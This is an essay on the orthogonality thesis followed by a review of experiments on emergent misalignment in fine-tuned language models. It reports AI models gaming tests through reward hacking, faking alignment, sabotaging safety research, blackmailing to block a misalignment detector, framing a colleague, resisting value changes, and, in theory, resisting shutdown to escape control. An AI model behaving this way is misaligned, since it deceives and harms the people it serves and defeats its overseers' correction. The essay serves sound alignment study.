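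The formula also ignores the agent's own ends. Plato's archer who misses on purpose would score badly, because only the reward he collects counts. Legg and Hutter set such cases aside when they called an agent that acts at random the least intelligent, "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly". Because their measure ranks agents on the assumption that they all pursue the reward, it would underrate a clever machine that had come to pursue something else.

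Specialists also score badly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low because it could only play chess, and a man who understood only poisons would score little better.

### The same planner with opposite aims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) put forward the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point can move along one axis without moving along the other. Bostrom imagined machines whose only goal was to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island, to calculate the decimals of pi for ever, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

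Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, including skill at prediction, because that sense matters most for working out what a machine would do. He took no position on whether Parfit's imagined man, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, is irrational, since the man can be an excellent planner either way. Hume's view that beliefs alone don't motivate action gives the orthogonality thesis some support, but Bostrom did not rely on it. He argued that even if some beliefs do motivate action, a machine might have desires strong enough to override them, or might never acquire those beliefs.

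Bostrom also argued that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek some of the same means, a thesis he called instrumental convergence. Staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources, for example, would help them achieve almost any goal. A machine whose only goal was to calculate pi would therefore have a reason to take over computers that people were using and to stop anyone from switching it off.

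A small example shows why planning skill can serve opposite ends. A program has to choose one of three doses of a medicine for a sick man, and it has data on his chance of survival with each. Engineers can give it either of two utility functions, which are rules that score each outcome, with higher scores for outcomes the program should pursue more strongly. One function gives 1 if the man lives and 0 if he dies, and the other does the reverse.

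| Dose | Chance that he lives | Expected utility if the goal is his survival | Expected utility if the goal is his death |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard | 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Tenfold | 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The program picks the dose with the highest expected utility. It gives the standard dose if its goal is survival and the tenfold dose if its goal is death. Either way, its expected utility is 0.9, the highest possible with these doses. It uses the same knowledge and procedure for both goals, as Kant's physician and poisoner might.

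A careless version of the program might pick the best dose eight times in ten and each of the other two once in ten. Its expected utility would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.78, about 87 per cent of the achievable maximum under either function. An observer can therefore rank the careful program above the careless one without knowing which of the two goals they share. The careless program's scores match under the two functions only because the numbers are symmetrical. If an untreated patient had a 70 per cent chance of living, the careless program's expected utility would be 0.80 when its goal was to save him and 0.76 when its goal was to kill him. The careful program would still achieve the maximum in both cases.

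The example leaves out how a learned system acquires its goals. In the example, an engineer writes the utility function separately and can replace it without changing anything else. Developers of large neural networks usually can't do this, because training adjusts a huge number of values that together determine both what the system can do and what it tends to do. If a system learned about medicines from the records of doctors who were trying to save their patients, it would see thousands of standard doses and hardly any tenfold ones. It might become better at curing people than at killing them, and it might also acquire a tendency to aim at cures, though the example doesn't show whether it would.

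### Gunmen, oracles and a million years

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defended the thesis at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He begins by conceding that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". A machine whose main goal was to be less efficient would not stay intelligent for long, and one whose goal took five planets' worth of material to describe could hardly function. Apart from such exceptions, he argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal.

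Armstrong starts with AIXI, an imaginary agent defined by Hutter that gets the highest possible score on the Legg–Hutter measure. AIXI pursues whatever reward someone connects to it, but no real computer could run it. He therefore imagines a being with comparable resources that has some goal G and sets out to design a realistic machine with the same goal. Anyone who thinks that no efficient machine could have goal G must believe that this designer would fail, and that a human society would also fail even with a million years, huge resources and a strong incentive to succeed.

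Armstrong supports the thesis for machines of roughly human ability by pointing to the variety of human goals. If engineers could copy a saint's brain into a computer, they could also copy a serial killer's. People also work hard at tasks they don't care about when somebody pays or threatens them. He proposes building such a threat into a single machine, where a simple component checks progress towards a goal G and punishes a cleverer component that seeks only to survive. The machine as a whole then pursues G, but only while the cleverer component can't fool or disable the simple one. Armstrong admits a similar limit to having a committee of human-level machines supervise a superintelligence, which could trick the committee if it were sufficiently superhuman.

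Armstrong's argument from oracles is better. An oracle is a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. An ordinary machine with goal G could ask an oracle what each of its options would lead to and choose the best one for G, so the pair would pursue G with superhuman skill. The argument is persuasive because every good planner has to predict the results of actions it rejects. The program in the dosing example can predict that a tenfold dose will probably kill the patient even when its goal is to save him, and a poisoner could use the same prediction. But Armstrong assumes that the oracle will answer anyone, and an opponent who thinks that great intelligence brings moral concern would expect it to refuse a poisoner.

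Armstrong also asks why the goals of intelligent machines should converge if their designers don't want them to. Designers with immoral goals would try hard to stop their machines from acquiring moral ones. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The joke challenges the idea that skill alone produces kindness, but a chess computer is a poor test because playing chess doesn't require understanding hunger.

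### Possible, easy and likely

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims: that every combination of intelligence and goals is possible, that none is harder to build than another, and that all are equally likely in the systems people actually build. The first two could be true and the third false, because people might mostly build intelligent systems with similar goals. Similarly, the owner of a safe can set any four-digit code as easily as any other, but some codes are more likely because owners often choose birthdays.

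Bostrom's thesis is about logical possibility, and he says in a note that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a website that explains ideas about AI, adds a strong form of the thesis, that pursuing a goal is no harder than working out how to achieve it. Its example is an alien who credibly offers us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, but we would be making them for the money. The example shows that reasoning about paperclips is easy for anyone with a motive, but it gives little indication of how to build a mind that wants paperclips for their own sake.

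Bostrom wrote that it would be easier to create a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, than one with human-like values. This was a reasonable guess if programmers had to specify the goal, since nobody can write down everything people care about. It is much less certain for a system that learns from human writing, which contains a great deal about kindness and very little about wanting to calculate pi.

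The boldest claim is that intelligence and goals have no correlation in the systems people build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers defend the modest claim about possibility, then write as if they had shown that intelligence and motives have almost no relationship. Fuller had drawn a similar distinction between logical consistency and affinity. Armstrong's paper gives some grounds for this criticism. It opens with a list of scientists that includes the humane Darwin, the vindictive Newton and Shirō Ishii, who directed lethal experiments on prisoners for the Japanese army. Armstrong takes the list as a hint that intelligence has little effect on ethics, but a few chosen examples can only show that such combinations of intelligence and character occur. To measure a correlation, he would have needed representative samples of scientists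 and of everyone else.

Armstrong's practical conclusion does not depend on the bold claim. He says the thesis is mainly a warning to designers that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. If 95 of every 100 highly capable machines turned out benevolent, intelligence and goodness might be strongly correlated, but people would still have good reason to worry about the other five.

### Go, promises and green cheese

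The argument that AI threatens human survival usually combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that "intelligence" changes meaning between these two premises. They argue that a machine would need general intelligence, which covers everything human minds can do, to escape our control, but that the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach given goals. If so, the argument is invalid because its premises are about different kinds of intelligence.

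In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) describes Müller and Cannon's main example, a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go. The machine might realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it would stop there and never realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that its goal deserves some thought. They think that general intelligence includes ethical reasoning, so any line between the thoughts the machine can have and the thoughts it can't is arbitrary.

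Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agreed that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but he expected it to change the goal rarely, because it would judge the alternatives by that same goal. A machine built to maximize paperclips, for example, would evaluate a switch to protecting ecosystems by how many paperclips the switch would produce. Häggström thought it might still switch under pressure, as when a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts the protection of ecosystems as its goal, and offers 10^17 paperclips if it does.

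Häggström also argued that intelligence involves rejecting false ideas as well as reaching true ones. A superintelligence can consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but it will reject it. Likewise, if "better" means "leading to more wins at Go", a clever machine will see that keeping promises is not better in itself. This reply overlooks that the machine could also understand what people mean by "better" and agree that, in their sense, keeping promises is better. In that case, Häggström answers, the machine might accept that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments and reply that it cares only about Go. Similarly, many atheists can say what canon law requires without feeling bound by it.

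Häggström's answer repairs the argument, because a machine that plans, persuades and breaks into computers better than people do could escape human control whether or not ethical reasoning ever motivates it. Müller and Cannon are still right that a superintelligence, if it excels at everything human minds do, will be good at thinking about ends, but they have yet to show that this thinking would change what it does.

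Häggström admits that part of his case is slightly circular. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maker couldn't see that ecosystems matter more, Häggström answered that a machine that changed its mind in that way would never have had paperclips as its final goal. This answer assumes that the machine has a fixed final goal. People often don't, which Häggström takes as a sign of human confusion. But a machine that learned its aims from many conflicting examples might also lack a single fixed goal by which to judge the others.

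### A better reasoner and the moral truth

Müller and Cannon's objection would be much stronger if there were moral truths for a superintelligence to discover, as moral realists believe. Some realists expect a better reasoner to find these truths and follow them. Häggström points out that this would also require that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the truths (he calls this cognitivism) and that learning them makes it act on them (internalism). He calls the three claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and grants that if they hold, a superintelligent paperclip maker would probably give up paperclips.

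Bostrom had already argued that the orthogonality thesis could hold even in this case, because a machine might plan perfectly but lack some other faculty it needed to grasp moral facts fully. Whether that is possible depends on what grasping them involves. Any machine that deals with people has to predict when they will feel wronged, so it will need to know a great deal about their moral beliefs. A superintelligence could hardly fail to grasp moral facts fully if that takes only more of this predictive skill, but it could if that also takes something like sympathy.

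Believers in the tall order can't take much comfort from it either, because a true morality might not favour human beings. In an example Häggström takes from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, if pleasure were the only good, a morally perfect machine might rearrange all available matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way and give up the rest of the universe.

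Armstrong suggested to Häggström that machines that reflect on their goals might settle on one of a few possible goals, depending on where they start. This would be an intermediate case between full orthogonality and a single moral truth. Designers would then have to find out which starting points led to tolerable results.

*Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, makes a smaller claim. Its author accepts that facts alone may never settle what a machine should ultimately want, but thinks this leaves more room for morality in how the machine pursues its goal. Plato's thieves are an early example, since they had to deal fairly with one another to get anything done. Bostrom answers that this good behaviour lasts only as long as it helps. A machine that calculates pi might treat people well while it needs them, but would destroy them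 once it expected that doing so would let it calculate more decimals.

### Intelligence as good judgment

The replies so far all use "intelligence" in Bostrom's restricted sense. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that seemingly technical definitions of human-level AI rest on social, political and ethical assumptions. If so, a critic could reject Bostrom's definition and hold that choosing worthwhile goals is part of intelligence. On this view, a machine that turned the planet into paperclips would be powerful but not very intelligent.

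The view has some support in ordinary speech, since we might call a brilliant accountant who devotes his life to collecting bus tickets clever but foolish. Legg and Hutter's own survey also gives it some support. It quotes Alfred Binet, who helped to invent intelligence testing, as saying that the fundamental faculty in intelligence is judgement, "otherwise called good sense". "Good sense" was also the suggested translation of Aquinas's *prudentia*, which requires a good end. Legg and Hutter take Binet to mean success in achieving goals, but his words would also cover choosing goals.

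Bostrom and Armstrong can drop the word "intelligence" and keep the thesis. Armstrong says that "efficiency" would be a better term, and he keeps "intelligence" only because other writers use it. The paperclip maker is just as hard to stop if we call it efficient instead of intelligent. The objection is stronger against people who treat a high efficiency score as a sign of good judgment. If a company promises ever greater intelligence but measures only how well its machines reach the goals it gives them, it has not shown that they would choose sensible goals on their own.

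### Values that come with the text

Francis Heylighen, a Belgian systems theorist, argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, cannot separate intelligence from values in the way the thesis assumes. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) starts with animals, whose knowledge and values evolved together. The bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry is both a prediction that the berry is poisonous and a rejection of it. An animal's eyes likewise pick out dangers and opportunities and largely ignore the rest, so its values filter what it perceives for relevance.

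Without such a filter, Heylighen argues, no mind could cope with the number of possibilities. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes roughly 4 × 10^88 possible sequences. A language model writing an answer of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could write 10^2000 different answers. No computer could examine them all, and he calls this the frame problem. Language models avoid it by predicting how a text would plausibly continue. He thinks the models absorb human values along with human knowledge, because they learn from texts that people wrote. A model asked to design the most productive possible paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material.

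The argument shows that a capable agent needs some values to direct its attention, but not that those values must be good. The poisoner also avoids bitter powders, and his hatred makes the taste relevant. Chess programs can also learn losing chess, where the aim is to get rid of all your pieces. They narrow down the possible moves in much the same way as ordinary chess programs, but towards the opposite result.

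Heylighen is also too optimistic about the texts. He thinks they are highly unlikely to contain plans for murder or embezzlement, but libraries hold many crime novels and trial reports. A system that can plausibly continue any text should be able to continue a villain's letter as well as a doctor's advice. He acknowledges that malicious users may get around a model's safeguards. He also acknowledges that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, though he expects better training to prevent this.

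He extends the frame problem to instrumental convergence, arguing that a machine trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips could never finish considering them all, from termites to sunspots to nesting birds. But generals win wars without listing everything that might go wrong. A dangerous machine would only have to plan better than the people trying to stop it, which is far easier than planning perfectly.

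Heylighen's argument is much more plausible as an account of what usually happens. A system that learns nearly everything from human writing is likely to pick up many ordinary human aims as it becomes more capable. Intelligence and values would then be correlated, but the correlation would come from the texts rather than from intelligence itself, and different texts or later training might weaken it.

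### Paperclips under competition

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, looks for a connection between intelligence and goals that does not depend on human texts. Its author accepts that a brilliant paperclip maker is logically possible, and that a superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly without caring about it. He or she disputes only the expectation that a machine which reflects on itself and keeps improving would hold on to a trivial goal it picked up in training.

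The reasoning is Darwinian and starts from a world in which many machines compete, copy themselves and rewrite their own programs. A machine built to make paperclips has to keep track of what counts as a paperclip while its understanding of physics changes completely. It also has to go on wanting paperclips after it discovers that it wants them only by accident, and turn down changes that would make it more adaptable. On this view, these burdens will put it at a disadvantage against machines that value intelligence for its own sake. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, an earlier post, made a simpler version of the argument, in which a machine that doesn't waste effort on useless paperclips eventually displaces those that do.

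The simpler version works if the paperclip maker diverts resources to paperclips while it is still competing. Suppose that two machines double their resources every year, but one of them uses 1 per cent of the new total to make paperclips. After 100 years it has 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, of what its rival has. But a patient paperclip maker would make no paperclips until it had won, and would grow as fast as its rival in the meantime. The April post anticipates this reply and argues that the machine would still need resources to keep its goal intact through so many changes. That may be true, but the post doesn't estimate how much it would need, and for a machine that can design spacecraft the amount might be very small.

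A machine might also defeat its rivals before selection has had time to work. The post treats this as the strongest objection, and answers that a machine with no rivals left would still have to repair itself, police its own descendants and prepare for threats it could not foresee. This shows that the machine would still need intelligence, but it could need it only as a means to some other goal. Competition also does not always favour intelligence. One reader pointed out in the comments that ants have thrived by being numerous and closely suited to their surroundings, and suggested that swarms of simple, fast-copying programs might outcompete brilliant ones. The reply was that ants survive only because they are not competing with us for control of the world.

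The author says it would count against the argument if increasingly capable models kept the literal targets of their training even when their picture of the world changed greatly, or if agents with rigid, narrow targets regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence itself. If neither happens and the author is right, competition will favour machines that want to become more intelligent, but this would not support Fuller's belief that coherence goes with goodness. According to the post, such a machine might still be "cold, and utterly indifferent to whether we survive".

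## Experiments on whether skill and aims change together in trained AI models

Arguments about paperclip makers concern machines that nobody has built, but researchers can test part of the question on existing language models by changing how a model behaves and checking whether its skills change too.

Developers make a language model in two main stages. First they train it to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. The model learns grammar, facts, programming and a good deal about how all sorts of people talk. Then they fine-tune it, which means training it further on far fewer examples. They may give it sample answers to imitate, or they may score its answers and adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely, which is called reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning can add a skill, such as solving harder programming problems. It can also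 change conduct and leave skill nearly unchanged, as when a model learns to refuse requests for malware, or it can change both at once. Developers can keep a copy of the model from before fine-tuning and compare it with the fine-tuned version, a comparison no one can make with a person.

### The same code for a different reason

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security hole. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad conduct after training on a narrow bad behaviour.

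Their most informative control used the same insecure code. Giordani (2025) explains in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that only the requests differed, because users now said they wanted the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching or testing a security scanner. Like models fine-tuned on secure code, models fine-tuned on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, so practice at writing faulty code can't by itself explain the misconduct.

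For each example in the two sets, Giordani calculated the direction in which training would push some of the internal values of another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Examples from the same set often pushed in similar directions, while examples from different sets pushed in unrelated or opposite directions, even though both sets taught the model to write identical code. Plato's Socrates distinguished a doctor who harms a patient on purpose from one who does so through ignorance. The effect of training here seems to depend on a similar distinction, between a programmer who betrays a customer and one who supplies what the customer ordered.

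In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and extended it to bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on wrong answers from any field made the model broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

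Wang and colleagues found a much weaker effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on mistakes people had made, including wrong solutions to maths problems and insecure functions from public software. When they excluded versions of the model that had become too incoherent, less than 1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. This might be because the people who made the mistakes meant no harm. But human writing also differs in style from model-generated answers, so unlike the control with the teaching requests, this comparison doesn't isolate intention.

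### What the change costs in skill

The usual test for emergent misalignment is a poor measure of competence. Researchers ask a model a few open-ended questions, and a second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish, but a model could still write clear prose after losing its ability to do algebra.

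Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, therefore measured skill separately. They fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen harmful datasets. For twelve of the datasets, they also fine-tuned control models on the same questions with good answers. They used 3,202 test items to look for eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. To keep the test fair, they dropped items for each model from the field it had been trained in. They tested skill with science questions, arithmetic problems and instruction-following exercises.

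Their main measure is the rise in misconduct as a share of the largest rise possible:

Shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived people in 20 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and 60 per cent afterwards, the shift would be 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The control models had shifts near zero. The table gives averages over the thirteen harmful datasets.

| Model | Shift towards misconduct | Change in skill (percentage points) | Change in share of coherent answers (percentage points) |
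|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B are the clearest cases of conduct getting worse while skill stayed nearly intact. Ministral-3-14B behaved worst but lost the most skill, so some of its apparent misconduct may be incompetence. For example, a model that has forgotten a fact may get the same score as one that lies about it. The last model hardly changed, and Domingues and colleagues suspect this is because their fine-tuning method left most of its unusual architecture untouched.

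The last column shows a loss of coherence that the skill tests don't measure. Even Qwen3-32B, which did slightly better on those tests, gave about thirteen more incoherent answers per hundred. A poisoner who knew as much chemistry as ever but sometimes talked nonsense would be less effective. But this loss isn't inevitable. Wang and colleagues report that Edward Turner's team made fairly small models, with 14 billion parameters, that gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time and stayed coherent 99 per cent of the time.

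Other groups have reproduced the basic effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5 per cent for models fine-tuned on good advice in the same fields.

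The exact rates are less reliable than the contrast with the controls. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of misalignment, including emergent misalignment, need stronger evidence. Domingues and colleagues cite their finding that rates for the same answers change considerably with the judge or threshold. A low rate can also miss harmful changes. Models that Domingues and colleagues had fine-tuned on insecure code scored zero on Betley's eight questions but had become noticeably more discriminatory.

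### Cheating with and without permission

The experiments with insecure code and bad advice used examples that researchers had made harmful on purpose. Developers can also cause misconduct by accident, through reward hacking. A model does this when it scores well on the measure used to train or test it without doing what the measure was meant to capture. For example, a programming model might earn its reward by making a faulty program pass the tests. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published in November 2025 by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that models that learned to cheat this way began to misbehave elsewhere.

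Jose and Stastny (2026) summarise the results in *Shallow Beliefs* and repeat the experiment on a smaller scale. Anthropic's cheating models cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research, and pretended to share their developers' aims. The most reliable remedy was to tell the models during training that cheating was acceptable. They still cheated, but the cheating didn't lead to other misconduct as it had before.

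Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. Its instructions contained hints about both tricks. As a control, the researchers trained other copies in a version where neither trick worked. They ran each condition four or five times because results can vary between runs.

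The researchers then scored each model's conduct from 0 to 1 by averaging ten measures. In one test, a model learns that a company is about to install a system for detecting misaligned AI, and has information it could use as blackmail to stop the installation. In another, a trading assistant can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. Cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly worse than models that never learned to cheat. Models that had been told cheating was acceptable also cheated, but otherwise behaved about as well as the models that never learned to cheat.

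A group at the UK's AI Security Institute also found that cheating led to some other misconduct, but found no measurable benefit from giving models permission to cheat. Wang and colleagues had found a narrower spread in 2025. Their cheating models gave no misaligned answers on the main test, but were more likely to pretend they had used a tool they didn't have and to remove safety checks. The evidence that misconduct spreads is therefore stronger than the evidence on how far it spreads or whether permission prevents it.

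There is less evidence about competence here. Blackmail requires a model to understand a company's plans and see how a secret could change them, so the models that attempted it had kept some useful abilities. But Jose and Stastny's score measures conduct, and their impossible tests couldn't show whether the model still programmed well when it could succeed honestly.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model permission in advance, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find faults. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate, and rated its own cheating more favourably. But when it learned to cheat, its conduct became even worse, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55, so its stated opinion of cheating poorly predicted how learning to cheat would affect it.

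### Preferences in order

The best-known study of what language models value, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), also relies mainly on opinions. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes each would prefer, changing the order of the options to cancel any habit of picking the first.

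The researchers tested whether the answers fitted a single ranking. Someone who prefers a parrot to a piano, a piano to a pony, and a pony to a parrot has no consistent ranking of the three, because the preferences form a cycle. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. The largest models produced cycles less than 1 per cent of the time. This consistency is close to one possible meaning of Fuller's "coherence", that a person's aims don't defeat one another.

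To allow for some inconsistency, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that each outcome has an average value μ for the model, which varies from one occasion to the next with a spread of σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If x is worth one unit more than y on average, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. The formula fitted more closely for models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects.

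More coherent preferences were not always better ones. The researchers also asked about quantities, such as different numbers of lives from each country. They calculated that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The same model might deny preferring one nationality to another if asked directly. Models with higher exam scores were more averse to gaining power by coercion, which supports Fuller's affinity claim, but they were also less willing to have their values changed later. That unwillingness would be dangerous in a model that values lives differently by nationality, though welcome in a model with good values.

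Later studies disagree about how stable such preferences are. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four subjects, including countries and animals. A single ranking predicted 94 per cent of the choices the researchers had held back for checking. But the study also found a gap between those preferences and the models' behaviour.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) questions the formula. Suppose a model chooses A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time. If it has one ranking with some random variation, it should choose A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. The study found that choices about moral dilemmas broke this rule in patterned ways, and that several rankings predicted the choices better than one. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*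 (2026) found large inconsistencies that depended on the model and the wording of the question, though it notes that people are inconsistent too.

These results are compatible, because a ranking can predict most choices in one format and fail when the wording changes. But they weaken the case for treating the rankings as final goals. If a man says he prefers his brother dead, but does nothing about it and gives a different answer when the question is rephrased, he is hardly pursuing his brother's death.

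### Scores that rise together

If more capable models regularly did better on tests of ethics and safety, this would be more direct evidence that skill and good aims tend to go together. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that many safety tests correlate strongly with general capability and with the amount of computing used in training. The paper's explanation is that some of these tests may largely measure capability, which makes the correlation weaker evidence about aims. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in skill as progress in safety.

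A test of moral knowledge does not measure a person's aims. A clever poisoner would correctly answer that it is wrong to poison one's brother, and he might do so more reliably than a confused but harmless man. A correlation between exam results and such answers would show that capable systems know what people condemn, which Bostrom and Armstrong never denied. The correlation could also reflect developers' choices, since they may put more effort into the conduct of their most capable models.

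The study is from 2024, and newer evidence is sparse. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and how easily harmful fine-tuning corrupted it. Of the eight models they tested, the two newest were the most resistant, but one may owe its resistance to its architecture. A model that resists harmful fine-tuning may still behave badly in ordinary use.

### Vices that arrive together

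On one reading of these experiments, training links good traits to one another and bad traits to one another. Wang and colleagues found that narrow training can reverse broad misalignment as well as cause it. They took a model corrupted by insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. A similar amount of good health advice, unrelated to programming, reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent. This favours a limited tendency claim. A company that trains its model to write secure code, perhaps only because customers pay for it, may make the model more decent in general.

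But these experiments connect one kind of conduct with another, whereas Fuller's affinity claim connects goodness with coherence. A model trained to deceive programmers acquires other vices, much as a model trained to help them acquires other virtues. It took 6,000 examples to corrupt GPT-4o and 120 to restore it, but the restoration may have needed fewer because it only revived good behaviour the model had learned before it was corrupted. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports almost immediate recovery in similar experiments, but attributes most of this to differences in the length of the answers. When those differences were removed, the models could be corrupted and restored repeatedly.

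On the other reading, competent systems with bad aims are easy to make, which supports a yes to the possibility question. Retraining on a few thousand examples is enough, and models such as Llama-3.3-70B lose little measured skill. Researchers can also change conduct without retraining. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it improved the corrupted ones. Vetter and colleagues did something similar to Google's Gemma 3 27B, and 62 per cent of its answers became misaligned while no more than 10 per cent were incoherent. This is much closer to replacing the utility function in the dosing example than critics of Bostrom's thesis might have expected, though it is less clean.

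Most of these results don't show that a model has aims. A model that recommends robbery in a quarter of its answers and sensible part-time work in the rest is not steadily pursuing anything. The blackmail and framing tests are better evidence of aims because the model has to act over several steps to get a result, though each test covers only one short fictional scenario. The experiments establish that a model can keep its skill when its conduct changes greatly, but they are weaker evidence that anyone has given a language model a lasting evil end.

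### Villains in the training text

Neither reading extends easily to other kinds of mind, because the link between one vice and another seems to come from human writing. Wang and colleagues looked for the passages that most strongly activated the toxic persona and found mostly quotations from morally dubious characters. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents in the same way and found villains, stories of domination, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Writers usually make a saboteur bad in other ways too, so a model that learns to act like a saboteur may also take on those other traits.

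Giordani instead proposes that harmful fine-tuning erodes the earlier training in good conduct and exposes the original text predictor. In the Qwen experiment, the corrupted model rated a murderous answer about as probable as the model had before it was trained as an assistant. But Wang and colleagues corrupted a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it also became broadly misaligned. That version had still been trained to be helpful, so erosion may be part of the explanation. On either account, the misconduct draws on what the model learned from text. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a model's internal activity before harmful fine-tuning helped predict which questions it would later answer badly.

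When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the human-written villainous web documents, the models became incoherent but showed little misalignment. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had generated from the same documents raised misalignment to about 10 per cent at most. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the role of assistant, and that answers to users' questions do this more directly than pages of fiction.

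The same explanation would account for Anthropic's remedy. A programmer who has permission to cheat on a test doesn't look dishonest, so a model that learns to cheat with permission need not take on a dishonest character. The explanation also implies that different texts could link different traits. Jose and Stastny tested this with about 19,000 invented documents in which reward hackers judge acts by their consequences. Learning to cheat had not previously affected how the model reasoned about ethics, but when it trained on these documents first, it gave far more answers that appealed to consequences after learning to cheat. They also describe an experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues that used documents to link a taste for certain cheeses with pro-American values, so that training a model in one brought out the other.

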